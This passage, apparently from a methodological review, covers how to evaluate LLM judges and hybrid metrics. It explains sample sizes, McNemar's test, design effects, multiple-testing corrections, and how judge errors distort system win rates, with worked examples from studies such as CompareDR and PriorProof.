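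Huang and colleagues tested this on answers by 20 language models to MT-Bench questions. After they removed the questions on which the judge's preferences formed many cycles, its rankings had an average rank correlation of about 0.86 with a ranking from Chatbot Arena. This system-level result can't show whether the fallback picks the right answer on individual pairs. It may not, because verdicts usually conflict when two answers are close, which is also when separate scores often tie.

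The opposite arrangement compares total criterion scores first and uses an overall verdict only to break ties. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, tested it on 120 Korean questions about health checkups. One version of their system answered with a single specialised agent and the other with several. The answers averaged 435 and 583 characters, far shorter than research reports.

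Four LLM judges scored every answer on up to seven criteria, such as numerical accuracy and usefulness, and the answer with the higher weighted total won. If the totals were equal, the same judge chose the better answer using the rubric and the patient's records. Two quality-assurance employees of the company that developed the system, neither with clinical training, also chose between the answers without knowing which version had written each one. They agreed with each other on 110 of the 120 pairs.

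For two of the judges, Kim and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs decided by scores and pairs decided by the second question. The ranges below cover the two human evaluators. The last row shows the result recalculated with half credit for tied totals instead of the second question.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tied totals | 46 of 120 | 17 of 120 |
| Accuracy when scores decided | 89.2–90.5% | 81.6–82.5% |
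| Accuracy when the judge had to choose | 76.1–87.0% | 58.8–64.7% |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 84.2–89.2% | 78.3–80.0% |
| Accuracy with half credit for ties | 74.2–75.0% | 77.1–77.9% |

The second question added 10 to 14 points for Gemini but only 1 to 2 for GPT-6 Sol. Gemini had more ties to resolve and resolved them more accurately. Lower accuracy on tied pairs is not a reason to skip the second question, because these pairs are likely to be harder and the alternative is to pick a winner at random.

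Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall. It agreed with each evaluator on 90% of pairs, and the evaluators agreed with each other on only two more pairs. Solar Pro 4 agreed with them on 73% to 75%, not far above the 67% to 68% from always choosing the multi-agent answer. It also gave no usable choice for 12 of its 28 ties. Kim and colleagues left those pairs out, which probably raised its agreement rate a little.

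If a hybrid metric uses the judge's overall verdict only when two answers' rubric totals tie exactly, a lead of 0.01 points still decides the comparison. Totals seldom tie exactly with long rubrics, so the judge would hardly ever be asked for an overall verdict. A developer could instead ask for one whenever the totals are within some small margin, but would have to choose that margin using pairs excluded from the final test.

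### CompareDR

*CompareDR*, from November 2026, uses both separate scores and direct comparisons. GPT-5.5 scores each report from 1 to 5 on 776 pointwise items and compares two reports, in both orders, on 323 pairwise guidelines. A task has about 19 items and 8 guidelines on average. For a market analysis, GPT-5.5 might score each report on whether a spending estimate states its assumptions, and compare two reports on whose analysis is more useful for the task.

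Most of the pointwise items concern responsiveness (whether the report does what the user asked). Guidelines cover reasoning, synthesis and nearly all of readability, and only the quality of evidence has many pointwise items and many guidelines. The protocol converts both kinds of result to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them where they overlap. Responsiveness and evidence each count for 30% of the total, and insight (reasoning and synthesis together) and readability each count for 20%. The protocol has no overall verdict, so it is a hybrid only in a looser sense.

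The table shows how often each method matched the single reviewer's labels on the 80 pairs.

| Method | Pairs matched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 69 | 86.25% |
| Direct verdict by GPT-5.5 | 67 | 83.75% |
| Pairwise guidelines only | 66 | 82.50% |
| OpenRS, with criteria written for each pair | 63 | 78.75% |
| Pointwise items only | 62 | 77.50% |
| Protocols of the three source benchmarks | 51 | 63.75% |

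The full protocol did better than either part, but neither part is a complete metric. The guidelines don't cover responsiveness, and the pointwise items barely cover reasoning or readability. The two parts also aren't independent, since the pairwise comparisons reuse findings from the separate checks of each report. The protocol's large lead over the source benchmarks is partly due to the judge models, because some of the benchmarks' protocols ran on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

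The comparison with the direct verdict is more important. The full protocol matched two more labels than the direct verdict did, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −3.75 to 8.75 points. If the developers finalized the weights after seeing these labels, even the two-label lead slightly overstates the protocol's advantage.

The full protocol made 11 errors. It missed all seven pairs that the reviewer called ties and picked the wrong winner in four of the other 73. A tie threshold might correct some of the errors on ties, but it would also turn some correct choices into ties.

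The small gain requires a lot of computation. Evaluating nine systems on 40 tasks used about 690 million tokens, including retries. Developers also get separate scores for each dimension, but these match the reviewer less often than the overall result does, so developers can trust the protocol's choice of the better report more than its explanation of that choice. Agreement was 78.75% for reasoning, 65% for responsiveness and 58.75% for evidence.

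CompareDR also tested whether the protocol detects changes to a report. An AI model rewrote 40 reports to be better, worse or equally good, and people confirmed the results. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, the full protocol identified 64.7% of 119 changes correctly. A version that turned every pairwise guideline into a separate score identified 41.2% correctly, including only 6 of the 40 improvements, compared with 32 for the full protocol. Both versions covered the same criteria, so this is good evidence for comparing reports directly on qualities such as readability. Each version's tie threshold came from the same 119 changes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

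### Training the combination

The value of 4 points for a verdict in the ResearchQA ensemble is a convention. With enough labelled pairs, logistic regression can estimate a better one, just as it fits weights for single criteria. Let C be an answer's coverage total and V the number of answer orders in which the judge prefers it. Then

s = w_C (C_A − C_B) + w_V (V_A − V_B)

The ResearchQA formula amounts to fixing w_V at four times w_C. Suppose the fitted weights are instead 0.05 for coverage and 0.40 for verdicts, so that each verdict is worth 8 points of coverage. For the earlier pair, with coverage of 20 and 25 and two verdicts for A, s is −0.25 + 0.80 = 0.55. The metric therefore predicts that A is preferred, with a probability of 63%. Fitting two weights takes far fewer labels than fitting weights for a long list of criteria, but testing the metric still requires held-out pairs.

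More elaborate training can combine whole models. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three reward models by training a small network on human preferences between chatbot answers. The network takes as input the reward models' internal representations as well as their final scores. The first column below gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. The second gives average accuracy over six groups of human preferences from a different collection.

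| Method | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Average of three models' scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Best single model with a trained network | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| Three models with a trained network | 68.0% | 61.7% |

Averaging the three reward models' scores was worse than using the best model alone, because the other two were much weaker. With training, the combination beat the best model alone, but most of the improvement came from the human labels. A network trained on one reward model gained 6.4 points on the familiar data, and the other two models added only 1.2. On the unfamiliar data, the complete method was only 1.4 points better than the best untrained model. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding up to four more reward models, and every larger set did worse than the set of three.

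### Different errors

If both the verdict and the criteria favour the wrong answer, a hybrid that adds, averages or switches between them can't correct the mistake. In both columns of the example below, the verdict alone is right on 70 of 100 pairs and the criteria alone on 66.

| | Many shared errors | Fewer shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 50 |
| Only the verdict right | 8 | 20 |
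| Only the criteria right | 4 | 16 |
| Both wrong | 26 | 14 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 74% | 86% |
| Accuracy of the hybrid | 72% | 76% |

The hybrid in the last row follows the verdict unless the criteria strongly favour the other answer. Suppose this happens on a third of the disputed pairs, and the criteria are right on three quarters of those. With many shared errors, the hybrid overturns four verdicts, correcting three mistakes and introducing one. With fewer shared errors, it overturns 12, correcting nine mistakes and introducing three.

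A hybrid needs parts that make different errors, and it also needs a signal of which part is more likely to be right, such as a large lead or a conflict between the two answer orders. In the second column, the criteria are right on only 16 of the 36 disputed pairs. If a large lead were no more reliable than a small one, overturning 12 verdicts would correct about five mistakes and introduce about seven. The hybrid would then be right on roughly 69 pairs, fewer than the verdict alone.

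Published accuracies don't show how many errors a hybrid's parts share. In the ResearchQA ensemble, the same model supplies the coverage ratings and the verdict, and both methods tend to favour longer answers, so they may share many errors. A developer can count the four outcomes in the example before building a hybrid, without collecting new human labels.

The same principle applies to pooling several judges. If three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 78%, and with nine such judges it is right on 90%. If they all make the same errors, the vote stays at 70% no matter how many judges there are.

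*LLMAdBench* shows how far from independent real judges can be. Each pair contains two versions of the same chatbot answer, with the same advertisement in different places. Twelve annotators chose a version or declared a tie on six questions, including which version they preferred overall. Eight leading models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched between 44% and 50% of the annotators' labels. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, matched 37% to 40%. After training on human preferences from other conversations, it matched 50.5% when the advertisement had a "sponsored" label and 55.8% when it did not.

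A majority vote of the eight leading models was significantly less accurate than the trained model for both labelled advertisements (p = 0.0037) and unlabelled ones (p < 0.0000001). The eight models agreed only moderately with one another (average pairwise kappa of about 0.4), but nearly all of them favoured the advertisement at the end of the answer. People shared that preference when the advertisement was labelled, but they preferred an unlabelled one late in the answer and before the end. A vote can't correct a preference that almost every model shares, which may be why the trained model's lead was larger for unlabelled advertisements. The trained model also had the advantage of learning from the same 12 people it was tested on.

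A natural way to make the parts of a hybrid metric err differently is to give one of them new information, but that information must also matter to the people who supply the labels. *CompareDR* checked important claims against outside sources and passed the findings to the judge. The findings changed some scores for individual criteria, but the protocol matched 69 of the 80 preferences with or without them. The reviewer saw only the question, definitions of the dimensions and the two reports, so a false claim that looked plausible may not have affected the label.

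## How many pairs it takes to support a difference in accuracy

Published improvements in metrics are often only two or three points, and some come from tests on fewer than 200 labelled pairs. A gap this small may vanish on a different sample of pairs, because each metric's accuracy would change slightly. Few researchers report how likely that is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which included any statistics.

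### The interval around one accuracy

A metric that matches the human label on 70 of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 70% on those pairs. Its accuracy over all pairs of the same kind could be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For an accuracy p on n pairs, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table applies this formula to a measured accuracy of 70%. The last column gives the Wilson score interval, which uses a slightly more complicated formula and works better with few pairs.

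| Labelled pairs | Approximate margin | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | 48.1–85.5% |
| 80 | ±10 points | 59.2–78.9% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 60.4–78.1% |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | 65.3–74.3% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 67.1–72.8% |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points | 68.0–72.0% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. The margin is widest at 50% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, 100 pairs give a margin of about ±6 points.

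The approximation can fail on small groups of pairs. *PriorProof* (2026) tests a score for how novel the techniques in a mathematical proof are, and splits its 76 pairs into four groups by score gap. In the group with the largest gaps, the score picked the right proof in 16 of 19 pairs, or 84.2%. The approximate interval would run from 68% to an impossible 101%. The paper reports the Wilson interval, which runs from 62.4% to 94.5%.

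These intervals reflect only the chance involved in sampling the pairs. They don't show how accurate the metric would be with other readers, other systems or another subject, and collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't show that either.

### Two metrics on the same pairs

Suppose metric X is right on 73% of 200 pairs and metric Y on 65% of the same pairs. Their confidence intervals, roughly 67–79% and 58–72%, overlap. Checking for overlap is a poor way to judge whether the difference could be chance, because it treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples. If the sample happens to contain many easy pairs, both accuracies rise together and the gap between them hardly changes.

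The gap depends only on the discordant pairs, on which one metric is right and the other wrong. In this invented example, there are 36 of them:

| | Y right | Y wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X right | 120 | 26 | 146 |
| X wrong | 10 | 44 | 54 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

If X and Y were equally accurate in general, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is below 0.05. With b pairs on which only the first metric is right and c on which only the second is, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

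χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Values above 3.84 correspond to p-values below 0.05. Here χ² is 15²/36 = 6.25 and p is about 0.012, so the difference is significant despite the overlapping intervals. The 95% interval for the gap itself is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 8 points ± 5.8, or 2.2 to 13.8 points. Two separate samples of 200 pairs would have given ±9 points, which includes zero.

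The two accuracies alone don't determine the result. If X and Y were still right on 146 and 130 pairs but disagreed more often, so that the discordant pairs split 56 to 40, p would be about 0.13. Readers therefore can't run the test unless a paper also publishes b and c, the two discordant counts.

When there are few discordant pairs, researchers can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using the χ² formula. The table shows how uneven the split has to be to support a difference in accuracy.

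| Discordant pairs | Least uneven split with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None |
| 6 | 6 to 0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 |
| 200 | 115 to 85 |

In *PriorProof*, a language model picked the right proof in 60 of the 76 pairs and the novelty score did so in 53, a difference of 9 percentage points. But the language model alone was right in only 15 pairs and the novelty score alone in 8, which gives an exact p-value of 0.21 and a confidence interval for the difference of about −3 to 21 points.

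The choice between the exact test and the approximate ones matters only for borderline results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models that differ in accuracy by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 without the "−1" correction, and the exact test gives p = 0.054. In simulations with 500 questions, the exact and corrected tests detected a real difference about 76% of the time and the uncorrected test 79%, and all three had false alarm rates close to 5%. Any of these tests is acceptable if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results.

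McNemar's test requires every verdict to be either right or wrong. If ties earn half credit, researchers can subtract one metric's credit from the other's on each pair and calculate an interval for the average of these differences.

### How many pairs to collect

The number of pairs a study needs depends on the smallest gap it should be able to detect, δ, and on the share of pairs that are discordant, d. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the true gap is δ, four out of five such studies would find a significant difference. The standard formula for paired data is

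N = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²

| True gap | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 pairs | 155 pairs | 233 pairs |
| 5 points | 312 pairs | 626 pairs | 940 pairs |
| 3 points | 870 pairs | 1,740 pairs | 2,610 pairs |
| 1 point | 7,850 pairs | 15,700 pairs | 23,500 pairs |

The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in accuracy, so almost no study that pays experts can collect enough to support a one-point improvement. It also grows in proportion to the share of pairs on which the two metrics disagree. Two versions of one judge with slightly different prompts agree on most pairs, so a small study can separate them. An LLM judge and a citation metric disagree far more often, so detecting the same gap between them takes more pairs.

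Testing the two metrics on separate samples requires more pairs than testing both on the same sample. With accuracies near 70%, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,310 pairs for each metric with separate samples, compared with 626 shared pairs. Kotawala found a similar reduction in 40 comparisons between language models, where the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

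With some software, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and plan for too few pairs. Many calculators handle only separate samples, and a common shortcut is to multiply their answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two metrics' results. Kotawala tried this with five tools, for accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. With three of them, the result was 515 pairs, about half of the 1,028 the study would need. Those three tools report the size of one of two groups, and the shortcut ignores the variation in the other.

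A study that is too small can miss real differences, and it exaggerates the ones it finds. With 200 pairs, 40 of them discordant, a gap has to reach 7 points to be significant. If the true gap is 3 points, every significant result in favour of the better metric overstates it by more than a factor of two. When a result barely reaches p = 0.05, a second study of the same size would have only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference, even if the measured gap is exactly right.

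Researchers can often measure the discordant share, d, before they collect any labels. If neither the metrics nor the readers' labels allow ties, exactly one of two metrics is right whenever they rank a pair differently. Running both metrics on unlabelled pairs therefore gives d.

Human labels on pairs where the two metrics agree don't affect McNemar's test, so a researcher who only wants to know which metric is better can label just the pairs where they disagree. For a 5-point gap in accuracy, with the metrics disagreeing on 20% of pairs, that means labelling about 125 pairs instead of 626. At roughly $16 a pair, the cost of two expert labels in the ScholarQA-CS2 study, the total falls from about $10,000 to $2,000. However, these labels don't show how accurate either metric is, and both could be poor.

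In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes another way to use fewer human labels when the aim is to evaluate answers rather than compare metrics. An LLM rates every answer and people rate only some. They rate more of the kinds of answer for which the LLM predicts human ratings poorly. A formula gives the number of LLM and human ratings needed for a chosen statistical power.

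### Nine comparisons on 400 pairs

*Judging the Judges*, Soumik's study of bias mitigation, is unusual in publishing its discordant counts. It ran several judges on the same 400 MT-Bench pairs, first with a plain prompt and then with one of several changes. In the table, "both orders" counts conflicting verdicts as ties, "reasoning" asks for step-by-step analysis, and "combined" does both and adds criterion scores. The gains and their 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts.

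| Judge and change | Only plain prompt right | Only changed version right | Gain in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 23 | 69 | 11.5 | 6.9 to 16.1 | <0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined | 17 | 47 | 7.5 | 3.6 to 11.4 | 0.0003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 33 | 62 | 7.3 | 2.5 to 12.0 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both orders | 12 | 31 | 4.8 | 1.6 to 7.9 | 0.006 |
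| Llama 3.3, combined | 27 | 45 | 4.5 | 0.4 to 8.6 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3, both orders | 14 | 26 | 3.0 | −0.1 to 6.1 | 0.082 |
| GPT-4o, both orders | 30 | 39 | 2.3 | −1.8 to 6.3 | 0.336 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, both orders | 16 | 19 | 0.8 | −2.1 to 3.6 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, combined | 39 | 42 | 0.8 | −3.7 to 5.2 | 0.824 |

Judging in both orders improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by almost the same amount as the combined method improved Llama's, but the evidence for Gemini's gain is much stronger. Judging in both orders changed whether Gemini was right on only 43 pairs, while the combined method changed whether Llama was right on 72. The extra changes mostly cancelled out and added noise.

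Soumik estimates that 400 pairs are enough to detect gains of 4 to 5 points. That estimate assumes 40 to 50 discordant pairs, but the nine comparisons had between 35 and 95. GPT-4o with the combined method had 81 discordant pairs. The smallest gain the study could reliably detect in that comparison was more than 6 points, so it would probably have missed a real 4-point improvement.

Far fewer pairs can be enough to support a difference if the disagreements all go one way. On 200 LLMBar pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 7.5 points lower when it judged each pair in both orders than when it judged in a single order (p = 0.0003). These figures are consistent with 15 discordant pairs, all favouring the single order.

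### Several pairs from one question

All these formulas assume that the pairs are independent, which is rarely true when one question supplies several pairs. If a metric overrates one of three reports on the same question, that can cause errors in the two pairs that include the report, and a faulty rubric for the question can affect all three pairs.

The design effect estimates how much information this costs. If each question supplies m pairs and the correlation between results on the same question is r, then

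design effect = 1 + (m − 1) r

Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent pairs. The 600 pairs in the ScholarQA-CS2 study come from 200 questions. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so the 600 pairs are equivalent to 375 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, this widens the margin from ±3.7 points to ±4.6. If the correlation were 1, the 600 pairs would be equivalent to only 200.

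For a comparison of two metrics, r has to be the correlation of the difference between them. If both metrics fail on the same questions, the failures cancel, and r may be close to zero even though each metric's errors cluster strongly. Researchers should estimate r from their own data.

When clusters are large, even a tiny correlation within them can greatly increase the number of questions needed to detect a difference. Kotawala examined a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. For one pair of models with a 6.6-point gap, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5. Detecting the gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with the clustering, which is more than the test contains. One model was much better in a few subjects, so the result depended heavily on which subjects the test included.

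Labels also form large clusters by judge. Five experts supplied the 1,200 labels for the 600 ScholarQA-CS2 pairs, or about 240 each if they shared the work equally. A correlation of just 0.01 within each expert's labels would make the 1,200 labels equivalent to about 350 independent ones. This matters if the metric is supposed to predict experts in general rather than just these five.

Resampling by question avoids estimating the correlation. For 200 questions, a program draws 200 at random with replacement, takes every pair from the drawn questions, and calculates the gap in accuracy between the two metrics. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval. Resampling single pairs instead would ignore which pairs share a question and make the interval too narrow.

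This works well with many questions. Arawjo, who simulated small evaluations, warns against using such intervals with fewer than 100 items. An alternative for small studies is to subtract the number of pairs one metric got right from the number the other got right on each question. A program then randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each question's difference, adds up the differences, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the total is at least as far from zero as the real total.

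Repeated judgments of one pair need the same care. *PriorProof* had its raters judge 12 of the pairs three times to test their consistency, but its main results count each pair once.

### Recomputing published differences

Xu and colleagues report the smallest published gap. Their best trained metric beat choosing the longer answer by one pair out of 129 (69% against 68%). The exact p-value for a one-pair lead is 1 no matter how many pairs are discordant. If about 20% are discordant, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −7 to 8 points. The result is therefore no evidence that the metric is better than choosing the longer answer, but it doesn't rule out a useful advantage.

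Yifei and colleagues' hybrid metric beat the direct judge by 3.1 points on fewer than 540 pairs. If every verdict were either right or wrong, this gain would be significant only if discordant pairs made up less than about 13% of the total. The partial-credit rule loosens that requirement, because a pair on which the direct judge contradicted itself can change the score by only half as much. If the judge contradicted itself on 20% of pairs and the hybrid changed the result only on those, about 200 pairs would be enough. The actual total could be above or below 200, so the gain is plausible but unproven. Yifei and colleagues also compared several kinds and lengths of rubric on the same pairs, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the best one.

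Hwang and colleagues state that the depth of the judges' expertise has "a significant effect" on their assessments. Their metric agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 57.3% of 75. These are different pairs, so the comparison needs the formula for separate samples:

z = (0.650 − 0.573) / √(0.650 × 0.350/60 + 0.573 × 0.427/75) = 0.077 / 0.084 ≈ 0.9

The 7.7-point difference has a p-value of about 0.36 and a 95% interval from −9 to 24 points. Its z is below the 1.96 needed for significance, and would drop to about 0.7 if each question supplied three pairs with a correlation of 0.3. The researchers see the strongest effect in relevance ratings, where the metric's agreement rose from 43.3% with near-experts to 54.7% with deep experts, but that difference has a p-value of about 0.19. Detecting a 7.7-point difference reliably would take around 630 independent pairs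 in each group.

Jahan and colleagues' results are harder to recompute because the size of their test set is unclear. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for each of the three sizes their figures imply. The last column assumes that 30% of pairs are discordant.

| Test pairs | GPT-4o, 69.4% | Linear model, 68.3% | Gap of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 761 | 66.2–72.7% | 65.0–71.6% | −2.7 to 5.1 |
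| 1,370 | 67.0–71.9% | 65.8–70.7% | −1.7 to 4.1 |
| 1,416 | 67.0–71.8% | 65.8–70.7% | −1.7 to 4.0 |

GPT-4o's lead is not significant at any of the three sizes. It would be significant only if GPT-4o and the linear model were discordant on fewer than about 5% of pairs, which is very unlikely for two such different methods. The middle size, 1,361 pairs, fits the exact accuracies best. The linear model's 68.26% corresponds to 929 matches out of 1,361, but to no whole number of matches out of 761 or 1,416.

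Even thousands of pairs may not be enough to support a small difference in accuracy. In Li and colleagues' test on computer programs, pairwise criteria raised accuracy by 1.4 points over no criteria, on 3,785 pairs. That gain is statistically significant only if one method was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 19% of the pairs.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

A non-significant difference between two metrics doesn't show that they are comparable, because with few enough pairs no two metrics would differ significantly. Researchers often draw that conclusion anyway. *Judging the Judges* avoids this mistake by describing its non-significant results as "no evidence of effect" at its sample size, and Kotawala likewise stresses that an unresolved gap doesn't make two models equal.

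To show that two metrics are equivalent, a researcher first has to state the largest difference in accuracy that would be too small to matter, for example 3 points. The metrics are equivalent within that margin if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. For discordant share d and n pairs, the interval is approximately the measured difference ± 1.645 √(d/n).

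The linear model and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same accuracy in the study by Jahan and colleagues. If 30% of pairs were discordant, the 90% interval for the difference is ±2.4 points with 1,370 pairs and ±3.3 with 761. The two are equivalent within 3 points if the test set had 1,370 pairs but not if it had 761, so the uncertainty about its size matters here. With 1,370 pairs, GPT-4o's interval runs from −1.3 to 3.6 points in its favour, which shows neither a significant lead nor equivalence within 3 points, but does show equivalence within 5.

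The researcher has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results and base it on the decision that depends on the metric. A 5-point margin can be too lenient. If a judge beats the length rule by only 6 points, a replacement could lose most of that advantage and still count as equivalent.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more pairs than detecting a gap of the same size. If the two metrics are truly equal and 20% of pairs are discordant, reaching 80% power takes about 690 pairs for a 5-point margin and 1,900 for a 3-point margin.

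A developer who wants to replace an expensive metric with a cheap one has an easier task. They only need to show that the cheap metric isn't much worse, so only one end of the interval matters. This is a non-inferiority test, and under the same conditions it takes about 500 pairs for a 5-point margin. The 80 pairs in CompareDR are too few. The 90% interval for the full protocol's lead over GPT-5.5's direct verdict would reach nearly 8 points, so a developer who switched to the cheaper direct verdict could lose more than 5 points of accuracy.

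### Testing many metrics

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. With 10 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%, and with 20 it is 64%. Comparing every pair of eight metrics takes 28 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so at a threshold of 0.05, ten tests each need a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method is never stricter and often finds more significant differences. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, then whether the next is below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. That result and all later ones count as not significant.

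If Holm's method is applied only to the nine comparisons in Soumik's table, the first four remain significant. But the study included 20 comparisons between judges and changes on these pairs. If we correct for all 20 and assume that the unlisted results had larger p-values, only the first two remain significant. The paper gives this number as two in some places and three in others, probably because Soumik also ran a regression. For Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, the regression gave a p-value of 0.0009, small enough to remain significant after correction, whereas McNemar's test gave 0.004.

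Correcting for the number of tests can also change whether an old result is significant. Xu and colleagues compared 12 metrics with human preferences between two models' answers from WebGPT. The best metric agreed with the human preference on 61% of 1,923 pairs, against 57% for choosing the longer answer. If the metric's choices were unrelated to length, about 48% of pairs would be discordant and the 4-point lead would have a p-value of about 0.01. That is significant for a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests requires 0.004. The lead would meet that threshold if the discordant share were below about 37%.

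A Bonferroni correction for ten tests multiplies the number of pairs needed for 80% power by about 1.7, so detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly 1,060 pairs instead of 626. For 40 tests, Kotawala calculates a factor of 2.11. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when all the metrics are tested on the same pairs, because their results are correlated. Arawjo prefers intervals for the differences that are just wide enough to hold jointly. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. It suits a first search through many candidate metrics, if the researcher then tests the best ones on held-out pairs.

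Testing repeatedly as the labels arrive causes the same problem as testing many metrics. A researcher who checks the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually find a difference between two equally good metrics. Stricter thresholds remain valid however often someone checks, but in Kotawala's example they roughly doubled the number of questions required. Fixing the number of pairs in advance and running the test once requires fewer pairs.

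## From agreement on pairs to comparisons of systems

Developers mostly use a metric to compare systems, averaging its results over hundreds of questions. Random mistakes partly cancel in such an average, but mistakes that favour one system remain however many questions there are.

### How random errors shrink a win rate

Suppose people prefer system A to system B on a share w of questions, which is A's true win rate. A metric matches the human label with probability a, whichever system people preferred. It picks A when it is right about a pair that A won and when it is wrong about a pair that B won. The observed win rate v is therefore

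v = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

The second form shows that the metric multiplies A's lead over 50% by 2a − 1. With an accuracy of 74%, a true win rate of 60% appears as about 55%. The better system still comes out ahead if a is above 0.5, but the smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. Detecting that a true win rate of 60% differs from 50%, with 80% power, takes about 190 human labels or about 850 choices by the metric.

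| Accuracy of the metric | True 60% appears as | Comparisons needed, relative to human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51.0% | about 100 times as many |
| 65% | 53.0% | 11 times |
| 74% | 54.8% | 4 times |
| 85% | 57.0% | 2 times |
| 95% | 59.0% | 1.2 times |

A mediocre metric can be useful if its errors are unrelated to which system wrote the answer, because four times as many automatic comparisons usually cost far less than the human labels they replace.

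The formula changes if the metric identifies one system's wins more reliably than the other's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers the general case for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra works for pairs. Suppose a metric picks A in 90% of the pairs that A won, but picks B in only 70% of the pairs that B won. If the two systems are equally good, A appears to win 60% of the time. If people prefer B on 55% of questions, A still appears to win 57% of the time, although the metric's accuracy is about 80% in both cases.

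### When a metric needs fewer comparisons than people

A metric can also exaggerate a real lead. Suppose that on every question, 60% of readers prefer A's answer. A metric that always picks the more popular answer chooses A every time, so A's observed win rate is 100%, even though the metric matches only 60% of individual labels. The 40% counted as errors are the votes of the minority. A handful of the metric's choices would be enough to identify the better system, while about 190 single human votes would be needed to do the same.

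Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe a trade-off between human judgments and automatic metrics. An average of human judgments is right in the long run but noisy in small samples, whereas a metric's average is steady but may settle on the wrong value. Across 1,324 pairs of machine-translation systems, BERTScore picked the wrong system 10.2% of the time. Bias accounted for 8.6 of those percentage points and would remain even with unlimited translations. The metrics did better than people only when the human sample was small or the two systems were close, and close systems are hard for both.

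### Errors that favour particular systems

The usual test on pairs ignores which system wrote each answer. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test can therefore miss a judge's bias towards certain systems, and this bias distorts a ranking.

Accuracy alone limits this bias only loosely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of cases can misstate a system's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 74% agreement, a true win rate of 60% could appear as anything from 34% to 86%. Without further assumptions, the better system is guaranteed to come out ahead only if its true win rate is above 76%.

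They also describe a case in which a judge completely reverses a ranking. The judge is a model whose own answers to two-choice questions serve as the answer key for several better models, each of which correctly answers every question the judge does. Every additional correct answer then counts as a mistake, so the best model receives the lowest score. Less extreme versions occur in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

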